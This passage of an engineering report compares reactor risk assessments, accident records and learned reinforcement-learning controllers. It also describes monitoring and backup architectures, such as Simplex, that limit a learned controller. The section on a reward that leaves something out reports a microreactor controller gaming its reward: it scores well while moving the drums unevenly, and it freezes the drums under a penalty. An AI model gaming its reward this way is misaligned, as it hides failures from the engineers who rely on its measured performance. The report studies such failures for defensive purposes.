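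Unwanted opening of the pressure-release valves is also among the three largest contributors, with between a tenth and a fifth of the total. Valves that open when nothing is wrong cause the kind of leak they are meant to handle. In the leading sequence of this type, the first tanks inject their water but a later step fails, so the large tank never starts to drain.

This fault is prominent partly because passive cooling made others rare. Loss of outside power, a major risk at many older plants, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the risk in the AP1000. The valves are therefore easier to justify than the loose plates at Fermi 1. They add perhaps 3 or 4 accidents in 100 million reactor-years, but they are part of a system that Westinghouse ranks among the most important for preventing core damage.

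### The British review

When Westinghouse wanted to sell the AP1000 in Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation examined this assessment in detail and concluded that it needed substantial improvement (*Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment of the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor*, 2011). Westinghouse had extended the model piece by piece since the early 1990s, and some of it still relied on calculations for a smaller predecessor, the AP600.

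The inspectors found that the model left out some common-cause failures and some faults that can start an accident. It also left out errors that staff make before an accident, such as leaving equipment wrongly set after maintenance. One part of the model included the wrong valves, and another assumed that hydrogen sensors would fail only once in a million demands. The inspectors found so many errors that they doubted whether Westinghouse had done an adequate independent check of the work.

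The inspectors then corrected what they could and reran the model. The core damage frequency rose, and the frequency of a large radioactive release rose by a larger factor. They did not publish the new numbers, because they wanted to know how much the errors mattered rather than to produce a rival estimate. Some of Westinghouse's assumptions were also pessimistic, and the inspectors still expected the AP1000 to be less risky than operating reactors of the same general type.

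Westinghouse suspended its application in 2011 and resumed it in 2014 with an essentially new risk model. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Success Criteria for the Probabilistic Safety Analysis for the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2017) gives the model's result for internal faults at power as 1.7 in 10 million per year, slightly lower than the old figure. Including fires, internal floods and shutdown faults brought the total to 9.4 in 10 million per year, and fires at power made up 71 per cent of that. The total still excluded earthquakes and other external hazards.

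The regulator's objective was one in a million per year and its limit was one in 10,000. The inspector thought the complete risk would probably exceed the objective but stay well within the limit. They also expected the figure for internal faults to rise once Westinghouse corrected the remaining weaknesses.

One of those weaknesses concerned the pressure-release valves. The designers had not sized the nearby pipework for the last set of valves opening at full pressure. A panel of experts convened by Westinghouse predicted that the pipes would swing by about 30 degrees and might break one of two lines from the emergency water tanks. Including this in the model raised the core damage frequency by only about 1 per cent. A shared fault in the protection system could be more serious. The same system opens the valves and starts the equipment that responds to a leak, so a fault could open the valves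 by mistake and also prevent the response. The Office for Nuclear Regulation listed this dependence among the more significant gaps still to be closed.

In the new model, the AP1000's low estimated core damage frequency also depends on ordinary equipment, not just the passive systems. With no credit for equipment in the two lower safety classes, the frequency rose to roughly one in 10,000 per year, about a hundred times the regulator's objective.

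Regulators accepted the design at the end of the review. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017), the regulator had closed all 51 outstanding issues with the design by 21 March 2017. It left 708 findings from the whole review for a future plant owner to resolve. *Regulators give design acceptance to the AP1000 power station design* reports that the acceptance was valid for ten years and could be extended. Toshiba, which owned the company planning to build three AP1000s in Cumbria, gave up the project in 2018.

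### Reactors that reach similar figures with pumps

The EPR, a large European reactor, cools its core after shutdown with four separate sets of pumps and heat exchangers. Burgazzi, Davidovich and colleagues (2012), in *Valutazione della risposta di sistemi attivi e passivi*, compared it with the passively cooled AP1000 in a station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the emergency generators. They put the core damage frequency of both reactors at around one in 10 million per year. The EPR achieves this through redundancy, which makes the plant more complex and more exposed to common-cause failures. They were no more confident about passive cooling, because its driving forces are weak and there is too little operating data to establish its reliability easily.

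The Italian comparison's figure for the AP1000 is hard to reconcile with Westinghouse's. Westinghouse attributes less than 1 per cent of its total of 2.41 in 10 million to all losses of outside power. That is less than about 2.4 in a billion, roughly forty times lower than the Italian figure, so the two analyses must differ in their assumptions or in what they count. The Italian comparison is therefore good evidence that redundancy can compete with passive cooling, but poor evidence that the two are equally safe.

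*Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison, using published figures for internal faults at power, excluding floods. The table gives some of these figures. "Active" means that the main emergency cooling relies on pumps. Second-generation plants are mostly those designed before the 1990s.

| Reactors | Emergency cooling | Calculated core damage per million reactor-years |
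|---|---|---|
| US second-generation, mean | Active | 23.6 |
| Japanese second-generation, mean | Active | 2.53 |
| EPR, US version | Active | 0.53 |
| AP1000 | Passive | 0.24 |
| ABWR, a boiling-water reactor | Active | 0.16 |
| ESBWR, a boiling-water reactor | Passive | 0.017 |

The ESBWR has a much lower figure than the ABWR, which fits the case for passive cooling. But the ABWR, which uses pumps, has a lower figure than the passive AP1000. All four new designs have figures far below the average American plant's, so much of the improvement must come from things they share, such as better separation of backups and the use of risk calculations from the start of design.

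The Japanese and American plants are pressurised-water reactors of the same generation with broadly similar safety designs, yet the reported American mean is about nine times the Japanese one. (The American plants listed in the paper average about 18 per million, counting each reactor once, which would make the gap sevenfold.) Narukawa and colleagues attribute the gap largely to how the analysts built their models, which is a reason to treat all these numbers with caution.

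They could not say exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap because they did not recalculate the results. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower. Japanese owners also added equipment after Fukushima, but by an earlier estimate the largest addition only about halves the risk. Loss of power contributes heavily to the risk of many American plants, but the gap remains when it is excluded. The age of the assessments does not explain the gap either.

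Many Japanese risk estimates are now higher than those published in 2004, even though the plants have gained safety equipment since then. The most likely explanation is that the earlier calculations were too optimistic.

Within Japan, the figures give some support to automating a task with a tight deadline. After a pipe break, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank and later switch to water collected at the bottom of the containment. The reported rates are 0.75 to 1.2 core damage accidents per million reactor-years for the four reactors that switch automatically, and 3.0 to 4.3 for the seven whose operators switch by hand. Two of the automated reactors also have an extra relief valve, which accounts for part of the difference.

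A modelling gap of seven to nine times is too small to explain all of the AP1000's hundredfold advantage over the average American plant, so some of that advantage is probably real. But the gap could easily explain the AP1000's advantage over Takahama 3, a 1980s Japanese reactor whose figure is only about three times as high.

### The reactor record

The IAEA counts roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation for the world's power reactors. Their accident rate depends on which events count as accidents.

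| What counts | Number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that melted much of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi | 3 | One in 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors melted in those accidents | 5 | One in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | One in 2,500 |

Counting accidents is better than counting reactors for most statistics, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Counting reactors makes sense when estimating how many the world will lose. In 2012, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry were studying radioactive fallout, so they counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors but not Three Mile Island, where the containment held.

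Defenders of nuclear power often object to counting Chernobyl because its design lacked a full containment and could gain power as it lost cooling water. Excluding it is reasonable when predicting accidents at an American plant. But if analysts exclude every design that has had an accident, the remaining reactors will always have no accidents on record.

Three accidents are also too few for a precise rate. If such accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence range runs from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. The calculated American mean in the table above, one in 42,000, is just outside this range, but it is not really comparable with the observed rate because it leaves out tsunamis and applies to plants that owners improved after 1979.

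The American record is a closer comparison, because Three Mile Island began with an internal fault at power, which is what the calculation covers. It is the only accident of its size in about 5,000 American reactor-years. At a rate of 23.6 accidents per million reactor-years, the expected number over that time is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is 11 per cent. One accident is somewhat more than the calculation predicts, but not enough to refute it.

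The comparison fails completely for Japan because the published mean of 2.53 per million excludes the kind of accident that Japan had. A Japanese plant could have an excellent figure for internal faults and still be badly exposed to a flood.

Fukushima Daiichi also allows a small, imperfect comparison of passive and active cooling. Unit 1, which had passive isolation condensers, lost its cooling first. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from the reactor, which kept working for about three days in Unit 2 and a day and a half in Unit 3. Unit 3 still had some battery power, and Unit 2's pump happened to be running when the power failed, whereas the operators of Unit 1 had just switched its condensers off. If the condensers had been on and Unit 2's pump off at that moment, the passive system might have lasted longer.

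### What a clean record would prove

No AP1000 has had a core damage accident. Four have run in China since 2018 or early 2019, and two in Georgia, one since 2023 and the other since 2024, which adds up to about 37 reactor-years of commercial operation by October 2026.

By the formula in the first section, T reactor-years without an accident rule out only accident rates above ln(20) ÷ T, or about 3 ÷ T, with 95 per cent confidence. The AP1000's 37 reactor-years therefore rule out only rates above 3 ÷ 37 = 0.08 per year, or one accident in 12 reactor-years, which is more than 300,000 times Westinghouse's figure. Doubling the reactor-years by including other passive designs would lower this limit only to about one accident in 25 reactor-years.

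The AP1000 would probably have the same clean record even if it were no safer than older reactors. At a rate of one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years, six reactors with a combined 37 years of operation would have a 99 per cent chance of no accident. Showing that the AP1000 does better than one accident in 6,700 reactor-years would take about 20,000 reactor-years without one, as much as all the world's power reactors have accumulated. A fleet of 100 would need two centuries to reach that total. Confirming a rate of 2.41 accidents in 10 million reactor-years would take 12 million reactor-years.

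### Newer and more automated aircraft

Airlines gain experience much faster. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. Thirty million flights without a fatal accident would be enough to show a rate below one in 10 million. The world's airlines fly that many in about nine months.

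Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations in its annual accident statistics. The first were the early jets of the 1950s. The second had better autopilots, the third had screens and computers that manage the route, and the fourth has computers that keep the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, as those on the A320 and A330 normally do. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. The fourth now has fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flights.

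The newer aircraft are simpler only in that they are easier to operate. They contain far more software and more connections between systems than a jet from the 1960s. Their accident record is no worse, so more complexity does not always mean more accidents.

But other things changed along with automation. Airlines with the money to buy new aircraft often have better training and maintenance, and fly to better-equipped airports. Engines have become more reliable. Owners also fitted collision and terrain warnings to older aircraft, so part of the improvement came from equipment shared across generations. Old aircraft tend to end up with poorer operators, which makes their generation look worse.

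Comparing types of accident helps with some of these problems, because a better airline should have fewer accidents of every type, while limits on the pilot's commands should mainly reduce accidents from loss of control in flight. Airbus has reported that fourth-generation jets have a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents about three-quarters lower than third-generation jets. This is fairly good evidence that the protection works, although Airbus makes only fourth-generation jets and so has an interest in the result. The protection also depends on valid speed readings, and Air France 447 lost it when those readings failed.

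The generations of the Boeing 737 can also be compared because they do much the same work. The earliest models had about one fatal accident per million flights, those of the 1980s about 0.25, and those of the late 1990s about 0.1. The 737 MAX, the newest model, had an extra automatic function called MCAS. It had two fatal crashes before completing a million flights, a rate of more than two per million. Because both crashes had the same cause, they are weak evidence of the MAX's accident rate after Boeing corrected MCAS, but they show that a badly designed addition can cause accidents even when earlier generations had become safer.

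### Chemical plants

Kletz's methods make chemical accidents less harmful, and analysts have measured this more often than any effect on accident frequency. In a 2006 survey, the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, identified 284 plants that had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes since 1999. It estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk from a large toxic release. Many of the plants were water works that had replaced chlorine gas with bleach or ultraviolet light. The survey counted people within reach of a possible release and did not compare the number of accidents before and after the changes.

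In 2003, Michael Elliott, Paul Kleindorfer and Robert Lowe analysed accident reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that sites with more hazardous chemicals, in larger quantities, had more accidents. This agrees with Kletz's advice to use less, but the evidence is indirect. A site with more chemicals usually also has more pipes, pumps and deliveries, any of which can leak. Its higher accident rate could come from its size, in which case halving the largest tank would not halve the number of leaks.

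A direct test would follow similar plants over several years and compare those that changed their process with those that did not. It would have to measure harm as well as the number of accidents, because a water treatment plant that changes to bleach may spill it as often as it once leaked chlorine, but a bleach spill does not send a cloud of toxic gas across a town.

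## How learned controllers differ from engineered ones

The automatic systems in the accidents described so far followed rules that engineers had written. An investigator could read the rule that closed the throttles at Schiphol and see why a height reading of −8 feet triggered it. A learned controller contains no such rule, because training produces its behaviour by adjusting many thousands of numbers. It can therefore fail in ways that are hard to predict by examining those numbers.

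### A PID controller on the fuel tank

The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller dominates basic process control, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). Suppose that the fuel tank now supplies a customer with 0.05 cubic metres a second around the clock, and a controller adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level steady. The error, e, is the target level minus the gauge reading, in metres. The controller sets the inflow to

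Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt,

where Kp, Ki and Kd are constants, called gains, that an engineer chooses.

The proportional term responds to the present error. If Kp is 0.5, a level 10 centimetres too low produces an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, which equals the outflow, so with this term alone the tank would settle 10 centimetres below its target. The integral term adds up the error over time, so it keeps opening the valve until the level reaches the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps sudden swings, but a slow tank doesn't need it.

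An engineer can predict the tank's behaviour from the gains. Without the derivative term, the level settles without oscillating if Ki is no more than Kp² ÷ 4A, where A is the tank's cross-section of 100 square metres. The limit here is 0.25 ÷ 400 = 0.000625, so a Ki of 0.0005 is acceptable, while 0.005 would make the level swing up and down. This holds if the valve responds quickly and stays within its range, both of which the engineer can check.

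### Training a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a state, such as the current gauge reading, the previous reading and the outflow. It responds with an action, such as a valve setting, and a training program gives it a reward, a score that might be higher when the error is smaller. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers.

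An untrained policy acts almost at random and would soon overflow a real tank, so training usually takes place in a simulator. The program runs the policy, records the rewards and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is usually slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, a reward 100 seconds away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A reward ten minutes away counts for only 0.2 per cent, so training gives the policy almost no reason to prevent an overflow that far ahead.

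Engineers can inspect the reward, the simulator and the training records, but the policy itself is much harder to interpret. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a network to hold a fusion plasma at the right height. The network has four layers of 256 units, with about 200,000 adjustable numbers. Unlike Kp, the proportional gain in a PID controller, none of these numbers has a meaning of its own. But the basic policy's only input is the plasma's height, so an engineer could still plot its output for every height on one graph.

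Trying every combination of input values becomes impossible as inputs are added. One controller in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) has eleven inputs. Testing 100 values of each, in every combination, would take 10²² runs.

Some learned controllers keep part of an engineered controller's readable formula. *PC-Gym* (2024) describes a policy that takes the form of a PID controller, so training chooses only the gains. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, put a PID layer inside a neural network and found that this made the controller more robust to unseen disturbances in a simulated chemical reactor. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a PID controller with a learned agent that searches for good settings. For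 nuclear plants, *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID control* proposes adding a learned signal to the existing controller when the load changes quickly.

### Simulations, tests and routine use

The table compares four applications at different stages of use.

| System | Stage | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holos-Quad microreactor | Simulation | Follow a changing demand for power | PID | Mean error of 0.15% of full power, against 0.37% for PID, in a short test |
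| PUR-1 research reactor | Test on the real reactor | Smooth out small power fluctuations | None reported | The reactor ran steadily; no error figures published |
| EXL-50U fusion device | Test on the real device | Hold the plasma's height | PID | Mean errors of about 1 to 5 mm for both; learned control used less voltage |
| ENEOS distillation column | Routine use | Hold a liquid level and save steam | Manual control | About 40% less steam |

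The Holos-Quad is a 22-megawatt design whose power depends on eight rotating drums, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side. Tunkle and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, trained their controller on a single 200-second pattern of power changes and tuned the PID controller on the same pattern. Their simulation treats the core as a single point, so it cannot represent one side running hotter than the other. The university's summary, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, says the technique needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions. Other groups have also used simulations. For example, the Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies (2026) trained networks to control a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) criticizes most such research for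 covering one plant at a time and reporting errors on single runs instead of reliability over many scenarios.

PUR-1, at Purdue University in Indiana, is a small teaching reactor cooled by natural circulation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary control rod. The first demonstration used an automatic digital control loop, and nothing in the laboratory's account suggests it was learned. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, so the later demonstration used learned control, at least in part. The laboratory does not explain how the team trained the model, or whether the model chose the rod movements itself or adjusted the loop that chose them. The reactor's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout.

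A separate Purdue project uses learning more cautiously. In the design presented in Chatzidakis (2026), written rules limit the available actions, and a learned model predicts the effect of each. A scoring system then excludes any action that would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

EXL-50U is a Chinese fusion experiment. It is a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring. A tall plasma drifts up or down unless a controller keeps correcting its position. In one series of 251 experiments, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused most of those.

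Xing and colleagues trained their policy for 100,000 steps, which is ten seconds of operation at the controller's 10,000 decisions a second. The policy then held the real plasma steady in more than ten experiments. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds of learned control. The plasma could have changed between the two periods, so this is weaker evidence than a simultaneous comparison. Researchers have also tried learned control on several other devices, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work from the United States, China and South Korea.

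The longest record of learned control is at a Japanese chemical plant that makes butadiene. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, because neither PID nor more advanced conventional control had worked well enough. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and the control-equipment company Yokogawa trained a policy in a simulator to do this instead. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed the policy's suggestions for six months and entered the ones they accepted by hand. In early 2022 the policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of tests, and it has now run for more than four years.

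These claims come from the plant's owner and its supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The policy replaced manual control, so the results do not show that it is better than a PID controller where PID works. By the formula in the first section, four years without a failure on one column rule out only failure rates above about 0.75 a year. However, the plant does not depend on the policy alone, because rules limit its actions, the ordinary alarms and automatic shutdowns still work, and operators can switch it off. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, several operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

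### Conditions outside the training range

A policy may behave badly in conditions that its training did not include, but it is hard to predict which ones. Tunkle and colleagues trained their microreactor controller at 55 to 100 per cent of full power. When they tested it down to 30 per cent, its mean error was 0.23 per cent of full power, compared with 0.60 for the PID controller.

A longer test, of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), gave the opposite result. The learned controller's mean error was 0.26 per cent, about 40 times PID's 0.0064 per cent. Changes in the amount of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, alter a reactor's power over several hours, and the 200-second training pattern was too short to show this.

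The PID controller did better because it sets the speed of the drums, so any remaining error keeps them turning until the error is gone. Nothing in the learned policy guarantees this. The failure was not dangerous, since the learned controller's error was small and the PID controller had the largest momentary error in the test. But an engineer might reasonably have expected the unfamiliar power levels to cause more trouble than a longer run.

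### A simulator that differs from the plant

A policy can exploit or depend on features of the simulator that the real plant lacks. At EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated height reading by 2.6 to match one real experiment and by 2.3 to match another. They trained a policy on a reconstruction of one experiment and tested it on a reconstruction of a different one. On an error measure that gives later errors more weight, the learned policy scored 14.1 and PID scored 6.7 (lower is better). Adding a simple integral term to the learned policy reduced its score to 3.1.

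The difference also appeared on the real device. In one experiment, the policy kept the plasma close to its target for 100 milliseconds while the plasma's electric current was nearly steady. When the current then began to fall, the plasma drifted and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their model and the device.

Engineered controllers can have this problem too. A conventional controller that the researchers calculated from a simplified model scored 96 in the same simulated test, much worse than the learned policy. Adding an integral term reduced the score to 9.2. In both cases, a simple component that corrects a persistent error without needing an accurate model provided the useful protection.

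### A reward that leaves something out

Training improves only what the reward measures. Tunkle and colleagues rewarded one version of their controller for keeping the reactor close to the requested power, and let it move the eight drums separately. In the short test, its mean error was 0.13 per cent, the lowest of any controller. But it moved the drums unevenly, and about two and a half times as much as the version that moved them all together. In the long test, it moved them about 25 times as much, and its mean error grew to 2.2 per cent.

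Uneven drums could heat a real core unevenly, but neither the reward nor the single-point simulation accounted for uneven heating. An engineer who looked only at the power graph from the short test would have chosen the controller with the worst hidden problem.

The researchers tried to correct this by penalising uneven movement. The controller still did not learn to move the drums evenly, and a heavier penalty tended to teach it not to move them at all, since motionless drums are perfectly even. The researchers solved the problem by changing the controller's structure rather than by finding a better reward. They gave every drum its own copy of one policy, and because copies with the same inputs produce the same movement, the drums stayed even without a penalty.

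### Acting on a faulty sensor

Tunkle and colleagues also added random errors to the power readings, and the learned controllers kept lower error rates than PID. Unlike a constant error, random errors partly cancel out over time. If the reading is always 5 percentage points too low, a controller that holds it at the target of 100 per cent will run the reactor at 105 per cent. The reward used the measured power, so training with such a sensor would have rewarded the wrong result. Tunkle and colleagues did not test a stuck or constantly wrong sensor. Chatzidakis lists a test with a small constant error but gives no figures for it.

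The clearest measurements come from computer games. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues altered the screen images fed to trained game-playing policies, by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the policies' scores fell sharply. The researchers chose the alterations to do as much harm as possible, so a stuck gauge would usually do less. But the experiment shows that a policy can keep acting on false inputs without any sign that something is wrong. A standard policy produces an action for every state and has no separate output for uncertainty.

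A PID controller does not detect a stuck gauge either, but an engineer can calculate what the controller will do. Suppose the tank is in balance and its gauge sticks at a reading 10 centimetres below the target. The proportional term adds 0.05 cubic metres a second to the inflow, and the integral term gradually adds another 0.05 over the next 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). The level rises by 75 centimetres in that time. The engineer can use this result to decide how far above the target to set the trip.

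An engineer cannot do such a calculation for the learned policy. A simulator with perfect gauges never produces readings in which a gauge stays still while fuel pours in. The policy might open the valve fully, close it or do something in between, and the engineer can find out only by running it with those readings.

### Why a failure rate is misleading

As with other software, the failure rate of a frozen policy depends on how often it meets a state that it handles badly.

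Suppose that a learned tank controller fails whenever the outflow doubles within a minute. If this happens once in 20 years at one depot and every week at another, the same controller will fail 0.05 times a year at the first and 52 times a year at the second. Years of operation without a failure at the first depot would be almost no evidence of how the controller would perform at the second. That record could also stop being relevant to the first depot if a new customer changed how often the outflow doubles.

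Retraining also weakens the evidence from past operation. Even a change meant to improve one response can alter others, because they depend on the same learned parameters. ENEOS and Yokogawa installed a revised model in April 2022, after the 35-day run, so the later record is for a different policy from the one tested. Chance also affects training. Tunkle and colleagues needed several attempts to get one of their controllers to learn at all, and another performed best after 1.2 million steps, then got worse.

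Controllers that run the same policy can also fail together. If 100 depots have independent controllers that each fail once in 100 years, the fleet should have about one failure a year, and the chance of ten or more in a year is less than one in a million. If all the depots instead run the same policy, and it fails only in a rare cold spell that affects all of them once a century, the average is still one failure a year, but all 100 happen at once. The fleet could go decades without a failure and then have enough in a day to overwhelm the emergency services. As with any identical software, the beta factor is close to 1.

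The same can happen within one reactor. The microreactor's eight drums share a policy that kept them even, but it also makes them all respond wrongly to the same false power reading. Sharing makes correction easier, because one update can repair the whole fleet, much as Airbus returned thousands of aircraft to earlier software. But the operator has to discover the fault first and have an older version without it.

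### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Nuclear engineers have worked on common-cause failures and rare accidents for decades, so many researchers look to nuclear power for lessons about AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this, which cover the early development of both technologies, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is thus about bombs and arms races, and its conclusions do not directly concern plant control.

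Ee and colleagues argue on engineering grounds for borrowing defence in depth. They describe a B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two others ineffective, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The accident supports using several layers, but it also shows that a single event can defeat most of them. Two copies of one AI model checking each other would have a similar weakness.

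Even so, Ee and colleagues use cybersecurity as their main model for AI because it offers especially rich materials, including catalogues of attackers' methods. This seems sensible where misuse is the main concern, because an attacker can search for gaps between an AI system's protections, whereas reactor designers mostly plan for faults and natural events.

Critics in Hatz's review object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, we can still learn from finding out why. Nuclear history also supplies concepts for describing the problem and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously.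 These are good reasons to study the nuclear precedent, but they justify copying a particular safety practice only if the relevant conditions are similar.

The strongest engineering objection is that reactor hazards are physically bounded and better understood than those of a general-purpose AI system. A reactor holds a known amount of fuel, its decay heat follows a known curve, and engineers know roughly when the fuel will melt. A general-purpose AI system can receive almost any request, and nobody has a complete list of the harm it could do. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that a risk assessment for an AI system should start from a defined set of operating conditions, which are much easier to specify for a reactor.

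Knowing the physics of reactors has not made every accident foreseeable. Engineers already understood boiling water before the Three Mile Island accident, but the crew's training had not covered how boiling affects the water level in the pressurizer. The physical limits on what a reactor can do are also very wide, since they allow a large release of radioactive material.

The objection is much weaker for a learned controller in a physical plant, where the hazard is the same whoever or whatever moves the valves. Engineers can also limit what the policy does without understanding how it chooses. Tunkle and colleagues limited each drum's rotation to half a degree per second, so a half turn takes at least six minutes whatever the network's output. At EXL-50U, the policy could choose only voltages between −180 and +180. No comparable limit exists for the harm that a general-purpose system could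 do by giving someone dangerous advice.

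## Independent protection around a learned controller

A plant can use a controller that nobody fully understands if something else keeps the plant safe when the controller fails. The owner can then base its safety claims on conventional equipment that engineers know how to test.

### Confining the controller

Bye makes this argument for nuclear process control, using the example of a learned tank-level controller. The controller receives a limited set of inputs and can produce only a limited set of outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended job and determine what can go wrong and how likely it is. Back-up safety systems deal with the consequences if it still fails.

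Bye does not think the back-up systems are ready for AI. Engineers traditionally justify emergency shutdown equipment through diversity, analogue backups and formal methods (mathematical proofs about a design), and the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment for this purpose. He writes that an AI developer may be satisfied with a system that is right 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

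Confinement makes testing easier, but a controller with several inputs can still encounter combinations that nobody has tested. Its failure rate therefore remains uncertain, and the protection must be reliable enough to allow for that. Suppose that the fuel tank may overflow no more than once in 10,000 years and that its trip fails once in 100 demands. If the operator does not intervene, the controller may then cause a demand on the trip no more than once in 100 years. The four-year record of the learned controller at the ENEOS butadiene plant rules out only rates above 0.75 a year. At that rate, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 7,500 demands to meet the same overflow limit, which is difficult to achieve with a single trip.

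Bye also leaves open when a system counts as confined. There may be hidden links between the controller and the rest of the plant, or common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. For example, the learned controller and the trip might share a power supply, or engineers might have used the same faulty software tool to design both.

### Setting the tank's trip

During a delivery, the level in the fuel tank rises 0.0015 metres a second. If the trip takes 120 seconds to detect the high level and shut the valve, the level rises another 0.0015 × 120 = 0.18 metres, so the trip must be set at least that far below the overfill level. An operator who takes 15 minutes to respond needs a gap of 0.0015 × 900 = 1.35 metres. If the operator's response has to finish before the trip acts, the two gaps add up to 1.53 metres, or 153 cubic metres of storage that the depot cannot use.

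This calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works. The trip's 18 centimetres are enough whether the valve is controlled by a PID controller, a neural network or a person turning it at random, as long as the inflow cannot exceed the usual 0.15 cubic metres a second. If the pipeline can deliver twice as much, both gaps have to double.

The calculation requires an accurate level reading. If the alarm and the trip both use the controller's gauge, a modest error in that gauge can defeat both. Suppose it reads 20 centimetres too low. The alarm, set 1.35 metres below the overfill level, then sounds when only 1.15 metres are left, which gives the operator under 13 minutes for a 15-minute job. The trip, set 18 centimetres below the overfill level, does not act until the fuel is 2 centimetres above that level.

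A separate float switch at the trip's height is unaffected by the gauge's error. The switch has its own errors, so the designer might add another 5 centimetres of margin and set the trip 23 centimetres below the overfill level. If one sensor is not reliable enough, the trip can combine several by voting.

### The Simplex architecture

A trip stops the process, which is often expensive. Runtime assurance is less drastic. A simple monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it before the process leaves its safe region. In the most common form, the Simplex architecture, a simple backup controller then takes over and keeps the process running. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

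At the tank, the complex controller might be a learned policy that fills quickly and saves pumping energy. The backup might be a PID controller or a rule that closes the valve. The monitor checks the level and applies a switching rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of this arrangement as limiting the learned controller's authority, which does not make that controller verifiable.

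The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A level 10 centimetres below the overfill level is still safe, but if the valve takes 120 seconds to close, the tank will overflow. The monitor therefore has to check whether the process is in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe. For the filling tank, these are the levels at least 18 centimetres below the overfill level. If the monitor checks only every 10 seconds, the level can rise 1.5 centimetres between checks, so it has to switch once the level is within 19.5 centimetres of the overfill level.

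Most processes need more than one measurement. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum upright on a motor-driven arm. The recoverable set for this system depends on two angles and two speeds. They combined these into one number, xᵀPx, where x is the list of four measurements and P is a table of weights. The number is zero at perfect balance, and the backup can recover from any state where it is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only when it falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the system could switch rapidly back and forth.

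Nesti and colleagues also separated the two controllers' software. A protected part of the computer handles the sensors, monitor, backup and motor control, and the neural network can only receive measurements from it and send back a proposed command. The monitor can also switch to the backup if that command is late. The two parts still share one chip and the same angle sensors, so a sensor fault could give both of them wrong measurements.

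### Barrier functions

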